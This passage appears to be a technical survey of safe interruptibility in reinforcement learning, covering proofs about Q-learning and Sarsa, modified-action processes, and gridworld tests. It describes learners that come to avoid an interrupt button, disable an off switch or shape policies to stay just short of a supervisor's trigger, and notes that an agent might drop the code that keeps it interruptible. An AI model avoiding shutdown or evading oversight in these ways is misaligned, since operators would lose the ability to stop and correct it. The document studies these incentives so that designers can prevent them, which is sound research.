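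### An agent that avoids the button

An agent that maximizes the reward it receives, including during interruptions, fails even the weaker test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. In state $s_1$, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_2$, while action $b$ gives 0.9 and stays in $s_1$. In $s_2$, action $a$ also gives 1, but an interruption there forces action $b$, which gives 0.

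Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is best and is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. With $\theta = 0.5$, the same policy earns 1 immediately, then an average of 0.5 on the next step, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even with no interruptions after that, the remaining steps would add only 0.5, for a total of 1.75. This is less than the value of staying in $s_1$, which is $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$.

| Policy | No interruptions | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta$ near 1 |
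|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $a$ | 2 | at most 1.75 | at most about 1.5 |
| Take $b$ and stay in $s_1$ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The reward-maximizing agent therefore stays in $s_1$, where nobody can interrupt it. If the operator later removes the button permanently, the agent's policy still has a value of 1.8, while the best available policy has a value of 2. This gap of 0.2 is the same at every step, so its average over time doesn't shrink either.

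A difference of 0.05 in expected reward is enough to make the agent avoid the button, even though nothing in the example gives it a dislike of the button. Raising $\theta$ makes the button more reliable, which increases the agent's gain from avoiding it.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning passes without any change. Given the action carried out, the reward and next state don't depend on who chose it, and the maximum in the target doesn't depend on which action is taken next. Interruptions change which table entries the learner updates and how often, but they don't change the targets. With infinite exploration, the table therefore still converges to $Q^*$, and the chosen policy becomes optimal as the learner's own exploration fades out. In the two-state example, Q-learning gives action $a$ in $s_1$ its full value of 2, however often the operator forces $b$ in $s_2$.

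Sarsa fails because its target contains the next action, which during an interruption comes from $\pi^{INT}$. Its table converges to values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \Big[ \theta I(s') \sum_{a'} \pi^{INT}(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a') + \big(1 - \theta I(s')\big) \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big].$$

These values are for an environment that includes interruptions. As $\theta$ approaches 1 in the two-state example, Sarsa's value for $a$ in $s_1$ falls to 1.5 or less, and the learner settles on $b$.

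*Safe-Sarsa* fixes this with a small change: it computes the target using a fresh action drawn from the learner's own policy, regardless of what the operator makes the machine do. In the earlier example, where the next state's two actions have values of 10 and 4, ordinary Sarsa uses a target of 2.6 if the operator forces the worse action. Safe-Sarsa with 10% exploration would pick the better action 95% of the time, so its target averages about 7.7. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe-Sarsa converges to the same table as Sarsa without interruptions.

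They leave open whether every algorithm can be repaired so easily, and mention policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of action values. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also rely on the table having separate entries. In a neural network, an update for one state shifts the estimates for others, so changing how often the learner visits one state can change what it learns about other states.

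### Any environment a computer could simulate

Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealized agent that must cope with any deterministic environment a computer program could generate. The best-known agent of this kind, AIXI, plans by weighing all computable environments against its experience, but it doesn't explore enough to be sure of becoming optimal. Orseau and Armstrong therefore use an agent devised by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, which goes through a list of all possible models, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally acts at random for $\log t$ steps.

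In the original design, such a stretch starts with probability $1/t$. This would force $\theta$ to grow as slowly as $1 - 1/\log\log t$, so the button would still fail 38% of the time after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability to roughly $1/\sqrt{t}$, which lowers the failure rate at that point to 7%.

The proof relies on the agent being able to discard wrong models. If a wrong model leads to a noticeably worse policy, then some sequence of actions of limited length will show that the model is wrong. The stretches of random actions keep getting longer, and infinitely many of them are not interrupted, so the agent would eventually try that sequence by chance and discard the model. The agent is therefore safely interruptible in the weaker sense.

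Nobody can build this agent, because it isn't computable. The theorem was meant as a counterexample to the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The counterexample works, but only for an agent that plans as if its chosen policy and its executed policy were the same.

### Several learners at once

When there is more than one learner, each can pick up habits from interruptions to the others. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Each car earns reward for speed and loses a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over to brake, except when Bob's car is right behind, because then braking might cause a crash. So Bob's car learns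 to tailgate. It incurs the small penalty, but Adam never brakes and both cars go faster. When snow falls and Adam needs to slow down, he can't brake without risking a crash.

The original definition is hard to apply here because one learner's best policy depends on what the others do, and the learners may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic* safe interruptibility, which applies to single updates. Given the current tables, the state and the action, the probabilities for the next table must not depend on $\theta$. There must also be some sequence $\theta_t$ tending to 1 that still lets the learners try everything infinitely often. This guarantee is weaker, because interruptions can still influence which of several stable outcomes the learners reach, for instance by making some states more common.

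Q-learning satisfies the definition if each learner observes everyone's actions and keeps a table entry for each combination, because the reward and next state for a given combination do not depend on who chose each action. But the tables grow quickly with the number of learners, so many systems use *independent learners*, which track only their own actions.

Independent Q-learners fail to exclude the effects of interruptions even in a game with one state. Two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. Interruptions force the first to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second learner already prefers 1. When the first plays 0, the first earns a point only if the second is not interrupted and chooses 0 while exploring, which has probability $(1-\theta)\,\varepsilon/2$. With 10% exploration, that probability is 5% when $\theta = 0$ and 0.5% when $\theta =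 0.9$. The first learner cannot distinguish the effects of its partner's interruptions from the rules of the game.

The fix is to tell all the learners whenever any of them is interrupted, and to have them leave those steps out of their training. Deletion went wrong in the LessWrong example because the decision to delete depended on where an action had led. Here the interruption comes before the outcome, and El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, for a given state and action, the remaining steps have the same outcome probabilities as in a system without interruptions. Bob's car would therefore have to receive a signal every time Adam took the wheel.

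Exploration must also decline more slowly when there are several learners. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose that with $m$ learners, both the exploration rate and the failure rate of the button can fall as $1/\sqrt[m]{n}$. This is too fast, because if the operators try to interrupt everyone on every visit, a given combination of actions may be carried out with a probability of only about $1/n^2$, and those probabilities have a finite sum. Using the $2m$-th root instead gives the required $1/n$ and matches Orseau and Armstrong's square root when there is one learner. Their second schedule, which El Mhamdi and colleagues base on $\log t$, does work. With five learners and the corrected root, each button would still fail 40% of the time after 10,000 visits. These are worst cases, and operators who interrupt less often can use faster schedules.

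### What the theorems assume

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, so an operator only has to correct the mistakes of a partly trained learner. But people also interrupt because the reward has left something out. If the warehouse robot's reward doesn't account for water damage, its optimal policy is to carry boxes in the rain. A safely interruptible robot is designed not to learn from being brought inside, so it will keep going out and someone will have to keep bringing it in. If that person is late, the robot will get soaked.

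The theorems for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, but a smashed robot can't become intact again. Infinite exploration is even harder to accept near a cliff, because the learner has to keep trying every action in every state, including the step over the edge that the button is there to prevent. The theorem for computable environments drops the assumption about reachable states, but its test compares the learner with the best policy from wherever the learner has ended up. An agent that has wrecked its surroundings therefore passes if it acts as well as possible from then on. Learners that must avoid irreversible mistakes need other methods, such as asking for help.

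Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also question the assumptions that the operator can interrupt in every state and that the learner always knows which state it is in. In their example, an adversary makes a state without a working interrupt button look like one that has it. A fully greedy learner takes the action that suits the familiar state and gets stuck at a heavy loss. If it still acted at random occasionally, it would eventually move to a state where the operator could interrupt it. The designer has to trade the probability of ending up with the optimal policy against the probability of escaping such a trap.

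The proofs also cover little of what happens just after a handback. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policies carry a running memory of past observations. While an external controller flies the drone, that memory keeps updating on manoeuvres the policy did not choose, and after handback the drone is more likely to collide with other traffic. A policy designed to account for interruptions had 74% fewer collisions after handback than the ordinary one. In these drones, the problem arises after training, so a learning rule that ignores interruptions does not prevent it.

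### Should a learner expect to be left alone?

An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again is acting on a false belief if the operator can still interrupt it. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, gave several reasons for wanting this anyway. One is that the interruptions may stop. Engineers training a Mars rover on Earth can switch it off and put it back at the start whenever it strays, but no one will do that on Mars. Another is trust, since a delivery vehicle shouldn't learn to behave differently when someone is watching. The institute also mentioned agents whose behaviour people need to keep adjusting.

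The rover argument is the most convincing, and the fast/slow example can quantify it. A safely interruptible learner would always run fast. Compared with running slow, this gains 10 if takeovers stop when training ends, and loses about 1.1 if they continue with a handback probability of 0.05. A designer who had to choose between the two policies in advance should prefer fast if there is more than about a 10% chance that takeovers will stop when training ends. But if takeovers are certain to continue, ignoring them is the modelling error described earlier.

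Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show what such a false belief amounts to. An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that knows the coin is fair but receives the same fixed reward $c$ whenever it lands heads, since nothing it does can matter in that case. In general, acting as if an event $Z$ were impossible is equivalent to maximizing

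$$R' = c\,I_Z + (1 - I_Z)\,R,$$

where $I_Z$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The equivalence requires that the agent be unable to influence the probability of $Z$. Interruptions often fail this condition, because people step in in response to what the agent does. With a high $c$, an agent that could provoke an interruption would try to, and with a low one it would try to prevent it.

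The coin example also shows why such an agent doesn't prepare for interruptions, because it gives no weight to the possibility of one. Orseau and Armstrong raise this problem with a machine that someone switches off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The operator would like it to finish or secure its work by 1:55, but a safely interruptible agent has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

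Newspapers described the 2016 work as a "big red button" for dangerous AI. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, replied that the work changes only what an agent learns from past interruptions. An agent that could foresee its first interruption might still act to prevent it, and one that understood its own code might have no reason to keep the part that makes it interruptible. The agent for computable environments plans ahead, but as if nobody will ever override it, so it does not address either point.

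*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a broader standard for interruptibility, under which operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for doing this. It recommends building these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. Orseau and Armstrong's $\theta$ is part of the agent and has to let some button presses fail while the agent learns. If the button must work every time, even in states where the operator always presses it, the agent loses the infinite exploration that Orseau and Armstrong's convergence proofs require.

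## Overrides as changes to the learner's action

Orseau and Armstrong's proofs cover one kind of override, in which a fixed substitute policy temporarily takes over. A learner's actions can also change because a filter blocks some of them, a supervisor inspects a policy and refuses to let it run, or a motor wears out. Langlois and Everitt built one model for all of these cases and used it to work out how different learning algorithms respond. Such changes can lead algorithms to quite different policies, even if the algorithms would otherwise reach the same one.

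### The modified-action process

Langlois and Everitt's model, the modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP), is an ordinary MDP plus the function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ introduced earlier, which turns the chosen policy $\pi$ (the "virtual policy") into the executed policy (the "empirical policy"). Rewards and next states depend only on the executed action.

The function takes the whole policy as its input, so what happens in one state can depend on what the learner would do in another, or on how the policy computes its actions. For example, a supervisor might examine a neural network's internal activity and let the network act only if that activity looks acceptable.

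To express an action constraint, let $A^C(s)$ be the set of permitted actions in state $s$. The machinery drops the forbidden actions and scales up the rest:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \in A^C(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is forbidden, the executed policy takes the other two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The formula breaks down if the policy gives all its probability to forbidden actions, so a designer also needs a default action.

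A supervisor's block moves probability from one action to another. If the supervisor catches a dangerous action $b$ with probability $q$ and substitutes a safe action $d$, then

$$P_A(b \mid \pi, s) = (1-q)\,\pi(b \mid s), \qquad P_A(d \mid \pi, s) = \pi(d \mid s) + q\,\pi(b \mid s).$$

The same formula describes a damaged actuator. If a robot's steering has failed, $b$ is "turn left", $d$ is "go straight", and $q$ is 1 in every state where the damage is present. Designers usually want the learner to ignore the supervisor's overrides when it learns, so that it doesn't try to get around them, but to account for damage, so that it doesn't break its own steering.

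### Four objectives that come apart

In an ordinary MDP, you get the same policies whether you look for the policy with the highest return, solve the Bellman optimality equation, or look for a policy that is greedy with respect to its own action values. In a modified-action process, these three methods can give different policies, and the third has two versions.

Langlois and Everitt ask whether each objective gives the learner either of two incentives. An adversarial state incentive is a reason to steer towards states where overrides are rarer or do less harm, for example by disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive is a reason to shape the policy itself so that the override doesn't apply. For example, if the supervisor lets interpretable networks act, a network might come to look more interpretable than it is.

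**Reward maximisation** means finding the policy that earns the most reward in practice. Evolution strategies pursue this objective by measuring the total reward of many variants of a policy and moving towards those that earned more. The total includes the effects of overrides, so a policy that maximises it is optimal for the modified process, and the objective creates both incentives. There is no convergence theorem here, and the evolution strategy that Langlois and Everitt tested is a local search, which can get stuck on a policy that is only better than its neighbours.

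**Bellman optimality** is the objective of Q-learning. The equation for $Q^*$ contains the rewards, the transition probabilities and a maximum over actions, but not $P_A$. Its solution therefore gives the optimal policy for the process without overrides, and neither incentive arises. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this solution with probability 1 if the step sizes are suitable and every action is executed in every state infinitely often. Their proof extends the earlier result on interruptions to overrides that depend on the policy.

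The condition on actions applies to executed actions, so an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner can fail to meet it even if it keeps choosing every action. The theorem therefore doesn't cover permanent constraints or motors that never work. If a filter always forbids an action, that action's table entry never changes from its initial value. Suppose that every step gives a reward of −1 and all entries start at 0. The entries for permitted actions fall below 0 as the learner tries them, so the forbidden action looks best, and the maximum in the update passes its incorrect value back to earlier states. A programmer can avoid this by taking the maximum over permitted actions only, but that makes the constraint part of what the learner optimises.

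**Policy value with the chosen next action** is one way to adapt Sarsa to the new model. Sarsa's target uses the next action, which here could be either the one the learner would choose or the one the machinery carries out. Virtual Sarsa uses the learner's choice, drawing a new action from the chosen policy much as Safe-Sarsa does. It converges to the same table as Q-learning if the policy becomes greedy in the limit and the condition on executed actions holds. Like Q-learning, it has neither incentive.

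**Policy value with the executed next action** belongs to ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa. Its table aims at

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} P_A(a' \mid \pi, s')\, Q(s',a').$$

These are the correct values for carrying out $a$ now and then following $\pi$ with overrides in force. But the learner picks the action with the highest value as if the system were certain to carry it out. It accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores a possible override at this step. It therefore has a reason to avoid states where overrides happen, but no reason to change its current action because that action might be overridden.

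| Objective | Algorithm | Policy it aims at | Avoids states with overrides? | Shapes its policy to avoid overrides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Best with overrides | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Best without overrides | No | No |
| Policy value, chosen next action | Virtual Sarsa | Best without overrides | No | No |
| Policy value, executed next action | Empirical Sarsa | Accounts for later overrides only | Yes | No |

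### No solution, or two

Empirical Sarsa's objective sometimes has no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the run, action 2 gives a reward of −2 and ends the run, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state. A supervisor forces action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty.

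Suppose the learner chooses action 3 with probability $\alpha$, less than 1, and action 1 otherwise. Action 3 is then worth $2 + 0.8/(1 - 0.9\alpha)$, which is always at least 2.8. That beats the 2 points from action 1, so a greedy learner should always choose action 3. But if it does, the supervisor will force action 2 at the next step, and the value of action 3 falls to $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$. Now action 1 is better, and a learner that switches to it makes action 3 worth 2.8 again. No policy is greedy for its own values. (The published proof has a slip in the algebra for action 3, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

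In practice, exploration would hide the problem. A Sarsa learner that explores 1% of the time never chooses action 3 with certainty, so the supervisor never intervenes, and the learner's table value for action 3 is about 9.4. If the designer turns exploration off, the supervisor forces action 2 on the first step and the run earns −2. Q-learning fails in the same way. A reward maximiser can do much better by shaping its policy to stay just short of the supervisor's trigger. It can choose action 3 with a probability of 99.9%, which is worth about 9.9.

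The equations can also have two solutions. This happens with the same actions if the supervisor turns action 1 into action 2 nine times out of ten and leaves action 3 alone. If the learner always chooses action 3, that action is worth 10 and is the best in the table. If it always chooses action 1, each attempt earns −1.6 on average, so action 3 followed by such an attempt is worth $1 - 0.9 \times 1.6 = -0.44$. The entry for action 1 is still 2, because it describes the result when action 1 is actually carried out, so action 1 is then the best in the table. Both policies satisfy the equations, though one is worth 10 and the other −1.6, and chance early in training can determine which one the learner settles on.

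This is a counterexample to the theorem that if a solution exists for Empirical Sarsa, it is unique and the algorithm converges to it. The proof compares the current table with the final one as if the same overrides applied to both, but here the overrides depend on the policy that each table produces. The results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still hold. So does the result for ordinary Sarsa under Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, because neither the probability of interruption nor the substitute action depends on what the learner chooses.

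### The off switch and the whisky

The best-known tests of these predictions use two small grid worlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In both, the learner loses one point per step and gets 50 points for reaching a goal. Each run lasts at most 100 steps.

In the off-switch world, the direct route passes through a corridor cell where the learner has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the run. Pressing a button elsewhere disables the interruption but requires a longer route. An interrupted run ends with a return of about −100, so a learner that accounts for interruptions should take the few extra steps to press the button, although Leike and colleagues wanted a learner that does not press it.

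The other world has a flask of whisky on the way to a pile of gold. Drinking it earns 5 points but raises the learner's exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. The desired behaviour is to walk around the flask.

In 2021, Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on slightly altered versions of the off-switch and whisky worlds. They added a cell to the off-switch world so that an interruption no longer depended on what had happened earlier in the run. They also shrank the whisky world to a grid of four cells by two. Random steps do little harm on a grid that small, so they biased the drunken agent's random steps away from the gold. They trained each algorithm 15 times for $10^8$ steps, according to the captions (an appendix gives 10 runs of $10^7$), and recorded which way the final policy tended to go at the first real choice.

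| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as desired in both worlds. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the best policy for a world without overrides. In that world the corridor is safe, so pressing the button wastes steps, and a drunk learner can still walk straight to the gold, so drinking the whisky just adds 5 points. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy account for both overrides, so they disable the switch and avoid the whisky. Virtual Sarsa's tendency to press the button rose near the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to instability from a fixed step size. In a third environment, which they designed, the algorithms also differed as the theory predicts.

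### Action change or state transition

The designer can make one algorithm avoid the whisky and ignore the off switch by coding the two overrides differently. For the off switch, the log records the action that the machinery carried out, as before. For the whisky, it records the action that the learner chose, which makes the random moves part of the environment. In the small grid, a drunk learner that chooses "right" moves right only 19% of the time. Its choice is carried out 10% of the time, and one in ten of the random actions that otherwise replace it is also "right". With the chosen action in the log, Q-learning would learn that choosing "right" after a drink rarely moves it right, and would avoid the whisky.

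For each override, the designer has to decide whether the learner should ignore it or plan around it. If the learner should ignore it, the designer models the override as a change to the learner's action, and otherwise as a state transition. The algorithm can't make this decision, because the rewards are the same either way.

Some overrides can't be recoded as state transitions. Langlois and Everitt point out that the recoding works only if the override depends on the policy solely through what the policy would do in the current state. This condition isn't enough when the log records single actions, because under the constraint formula above, the replacement for a forbidden action depends on the probabilities of the permitted ones. If the learner changes those probabilities, the same forbidden choice has different results, and older entries in the log no longer describe the environment.

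Leike and colleagues had a simpler explanation for the difference between the algorithms. They argued that an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning learns the best policy as if it could follow that policy, while an on-policy algorithm such as Sarsa adapts to the defects of the policy it actually follows. This suggests the convenient rule that off-policy learners are safe to interrupt and on-policy learners are not.

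Virtual Sarsa is an exception to the rule. It is on-policy, because it evaluates its own current policy, but like Q-learning it leaves the off switch alone and drinks the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but only evolution strategies account for an override at the present step. Even Q-learning accounts for overrides if its log records chosen actions.

A detail in the 2017 experiments also fits badly with the rule. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and turned off one of its standard features, the multi-step target. With that feature set to three steps, the target is

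$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \max_b Q(s_{t+3}, b).$$

Only the last term of the target assumes that the learner's chosen actions will be carried out. The second and third rewards come from the actions actually executed, including those taken while drunk, and with this target Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The important details are which action the log records and whether the target includes the effects of later overrides, and the label "off-policy" does not specify either.

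### Redrawing the causal diagram

Langlois and Everitt found the two incentives by drawing influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and rewards whose arrows show causal influence. The override function affects reward by determining which actions happen. It can also affect reward through the learner, if training adapts the policy to the override function. There can be a policy incentive if these two routes first meet at an action, and a state incentive if they first meet at a state or later.

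*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) redraws the diagram. The original has an arrow from the override function to a decision node, which wrongly suggests that the learner observes the override before it acts. In the new version, each decision influences the next state only through a second variable, the possibly overridden action, and the learner can't condition its decision on that variable. A separate layer of the graph contains the rules that generate each variable, with an arrow from the override rule to the learner's decision rule.

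One can test for that arrow by changing the override rule, retraining the learner and checking whether the policy changes. Retraining is necessary because a finished policy can no longer adapt to a new rule. The new diagram assumes an agent that maximises its expected return, so it describes the evolution strategy better than Q-learning. A Q-learner retrained under a different override rule should learn the same policy, provided that the log records executed actions and the learner still gets to try every action in every state.

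Kenton and colleagues also say that conclusions about incentives drawn from such diagrams are reliable only if no rule other than the agents' own decision rules responds to another rule in the system. A supervisor who inspects the policy, or who becomes stricter as the policy changes, violates this condition, and the modified-action process explicitly allows for such supervisors. This doesn't affect the convergence proofs, which don't use the diagrams.

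### Neural networks trained by policy gradients

The theorems concern tables of action values. Many current systems use policy gradients instead, adjusting the parameters $\theta$ of a network that outputs the policy. A typical update moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where the advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better things went after action $a_t$ than the learner would normally expect in that state. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) supplies the expectation.

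Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, in one small experiment where the override mechanism favoured actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the other algorithms, dividing its choices about equally between the best and the middling action. It earned −0.54 on average, compared with 0.55 for the evolution strategy and −0.46 for the rest. They left the explanation to later work.

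*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) differentiates the executed policy when a fixed external policy replaces the actor in certain states. On an overridden step, the probability of the executed action doesn't depend on the actor's parameters $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. A hard override therefore masks that step, and the actor learns only from the remaining steps. As a result, the actor's policy can stay unreliable in states where overrides are frequent.

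An actor trained with this mask can still learn to avoid overrides, as Empirical Sarsa does, whereas Q-learning is indifferent to them. The mask removes the overridden steps, but the advantages of earlier actions still include the reward lost during the override. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, a masked actor would learn to stay in the state where nobody can interrupt it, because moving to the other state leads to lower returns.

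Conrad and colleagues trained their simulated drones with such a mask. They removed overridden steps from the actor's update but trained the critic on the flight as it happened. The program drew the start, length and type of each training interruption at random, regardless of how the drone was flying, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drones would have learned to avoid overrides. Masking alone didn't make handback safe, since the ordinary policy that collided so often after handback had trained with the mask too, on the same kinds of interruption. The designs that did better also received the policy's last proposed action and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. Wiping the ordinary policy's memory at handback made it perform worse, because this also erased useful information about the surrounding traffic.

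If the constraint is available to the learner in advance, the learner can build it into the policy. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes the usual method. Before the network turns its scores into probabilities, the program sets the scores of forbidden actions to minus infinity. The resulting probabilities follow the constraint formula from the start of this section, and the update uses them. The chosen and executed policies are then the same, and the learner optimises its behaviour within the constraint.

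The choice between action change and state transition also has a counterpart here. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied a safety filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A programmer can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. For actor-critic methods that choose actions at random from a distribution and use a critic of states alone, they prove that the two codings produce identical updates at every step. The critic sees the same states and rewards in both cases, and the update uses the probability of the unfiltered action in both. So the choice that reverses Q-learning's behaviour in the whisky world makes no difference to these learners, which take the filter into account either way. (The proof covers basic actor-critic methods. Markgraf and colleagues leave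 out widely used variants such as PPO, the method behind the drones.)

The two codings do differ for deterministic policies, whose critics also take the action as an input. Suppose a valve can safely open to any setting up to 1, the best setting is 0.7, and the learner chooses 1.4. The filter sets the valve to 1. It would have done the same for a choice of 1.3, so the learner earns no more reward by lowering its choice slightly. If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic is flat above 1 and gives no slope to follow, though an imperfect one may happen to slope the right way. If the filter is part of the policy, the slope is exactly zero, because changing the choice slightly doesn't change the executed action. In experiments, Markgraf and colleagues found that this problem did more harm when the filter was part of the policy.

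When the filter is part of the environment, a common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the chosen and the executed action. This makes the reward slope towards the safe range again, but it also gives the learner a new reason to avoid overrides. That is reasonable when the override enforces a valve limit, but penalising an operator's interruptions would teach the learner to avoid them, which safe interruptibility is meant to prevent.

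A critic that takes actions as input could also be used to imitate Virtual Sarsa. The program would store the executed action but compute the critic's target from the next action the actor would choose, before any filter or operator changed it. With a tabular critic and enough exploration, this makes the learner ignore overrides. But a network has to extrapolate to actions that the filter never lets through, and Langlois and Everitt's theorem doesn't guarantee that its estimates for those actions will be accurate.

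## What an override tells the learner

The person who carries the warehouse robot in from the rain knows that water can damage it, but a safely interruptible robot makes no use of that knowledge. In the opposite approach, the learner treats an override as evidence of what the operator objects to and changes its behaviour in response.

A human override suggests that something was wrong. Its timing suggests which behaviour was wrong, and what the person did next suggests what the learner should have done. Each inference depends on assumptions about how people supervise machines, and researchers have only recently begun to check these assumptions against recordings.

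### Hidden costs that add up

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, use only the fact that an operator ended the run. One of their examples is a passenger in a self-driving car who puts up with some rough driving and then stops the ride. Each action in each state has a cost $c(s,a)$, which the learner never observes and which can be negative for behaviour the passenger likes. The passenger adds up the costs, and at step $h$ the ride ends with probability

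$$\rho\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t,a_t) - b\Big), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function $\rho$ turns any number into a probability, and $b$ sets how patient the passenger is at the start. After the ride ends, the process stays in an absorbing state with no reward. (This coding was a mistake in the fast/slow example, where the operator later gave control back. Here the run really does end.)

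Suppose that $b$ is 6, that each sharp lane change costs 2, and that nothing else costs anything.

| Sharp lane changes so far | Chance that the ride ends at each step | Average steps until it ends, with no more lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 404 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 2 | 12% | 8.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 |

The position of the cars on the road is not a Markov state in this model, because two identical scenes can have different chances of termination. But the past matters only through the sum of the costs. If the state includes the accumulated cost $C$, the pair $(s,C)$ is Markov, since the next value of $C$ is the old one plus the cost of the next action. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a policy based on this pair alone can do as well as the best policy with access to the whole history. With $C$ counting the cost of the current action, the Bellman equation is

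$$Q^\pi(s,a,C) = r(s,a) + \big(1-\rho(C-b)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a',C+c(s',a'))\big].$$

The probability that the ride continues replaces the discount factor. This probability falls as costs accumulate, so future rewards count for less.

This can produce behaviour that the passenger would hate. Suppose that driving earns 1 per step and a sharp lane change earns an extra 10. The first lane change shortens the expected ride by about 350 steps, so it loses far more reward than it gains. But after two lane changes the ride has only about 8 steps left, and a third gains 10 while losing about 6, so it increases the total reward. The passenger's discomfort affects the learner's choices only because it shortens the ride.

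### Learning from rides that did not end

To estimate the costs, Tennenholtz and colleagues treat every step as a toss of a biased coin. The learner looks for the costs that make the whole record of tosses most probable, which means maximizing

$$\sum_{\text{steps that continued}} \log(1-\rho_h) \;+\; \sum_{\text{steps that ended the ride}} \log \rho_h \;-\; \lambda\,\|c\|^2,$$

where $\rho_h$ is the termination probability that the estimated costs imply at that step. The last term keeps the estimates small where there is little evidence.

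The learner needs the steps that continued as well as the terminations, because terminations alone don't give a rate. Suppose passengers ended 18 rides at steps with exactly one sharp lane change behind them. That could be 18 out of 20 such steps or 18 out of a million. If it was 18 out of 1,000, the termination probability is 1.8%, so the number inside $\rho$ must be about −4 and, with $b = 6$, the lane change must have a cost of about 2. The steps that continued also help the learner assign costs to different events. When a ride ends after a sharp lane change and some hard braking, rides with only one of the two show which of them passengers tolerate.

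Because every step provides feedback, the error in the estimated cost can be bounded separately for each action in each state. This bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action has been taken in that state. Earlier work on runs that give feedback only at the end bounded a combined error over all states and actions, which led to algorithms that were too slow to run.

The bound also grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/[\rho(1-\rho)]$. At best, $\kappa$ is 4, when the chance of termination is always 50%. It is about 405 for the patient passenger in the example. Passengers who almost never or almost always object are hard to learn from, because one more mistake barely changes the chance of termination.

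The algorithm built on this estimate is optimistic. Where it has little data, it assumes higher rewards and lower costs than it has measured, which leads it to try things out. Over $K$ runs its regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, is with high probability at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\kappa\, S^2 A^2 H^{8.5} L^3 K},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of a run and $L$ limits the size of the costs. Since the bound grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per run tends to zero, and four times as many runs halve the bound on it. But doubling the length of a run multiplies the bound by about 19. The theorem shows that a learner can find the best policy from terminations alone, and is much too loose to tell an engineer how many rides that would take.

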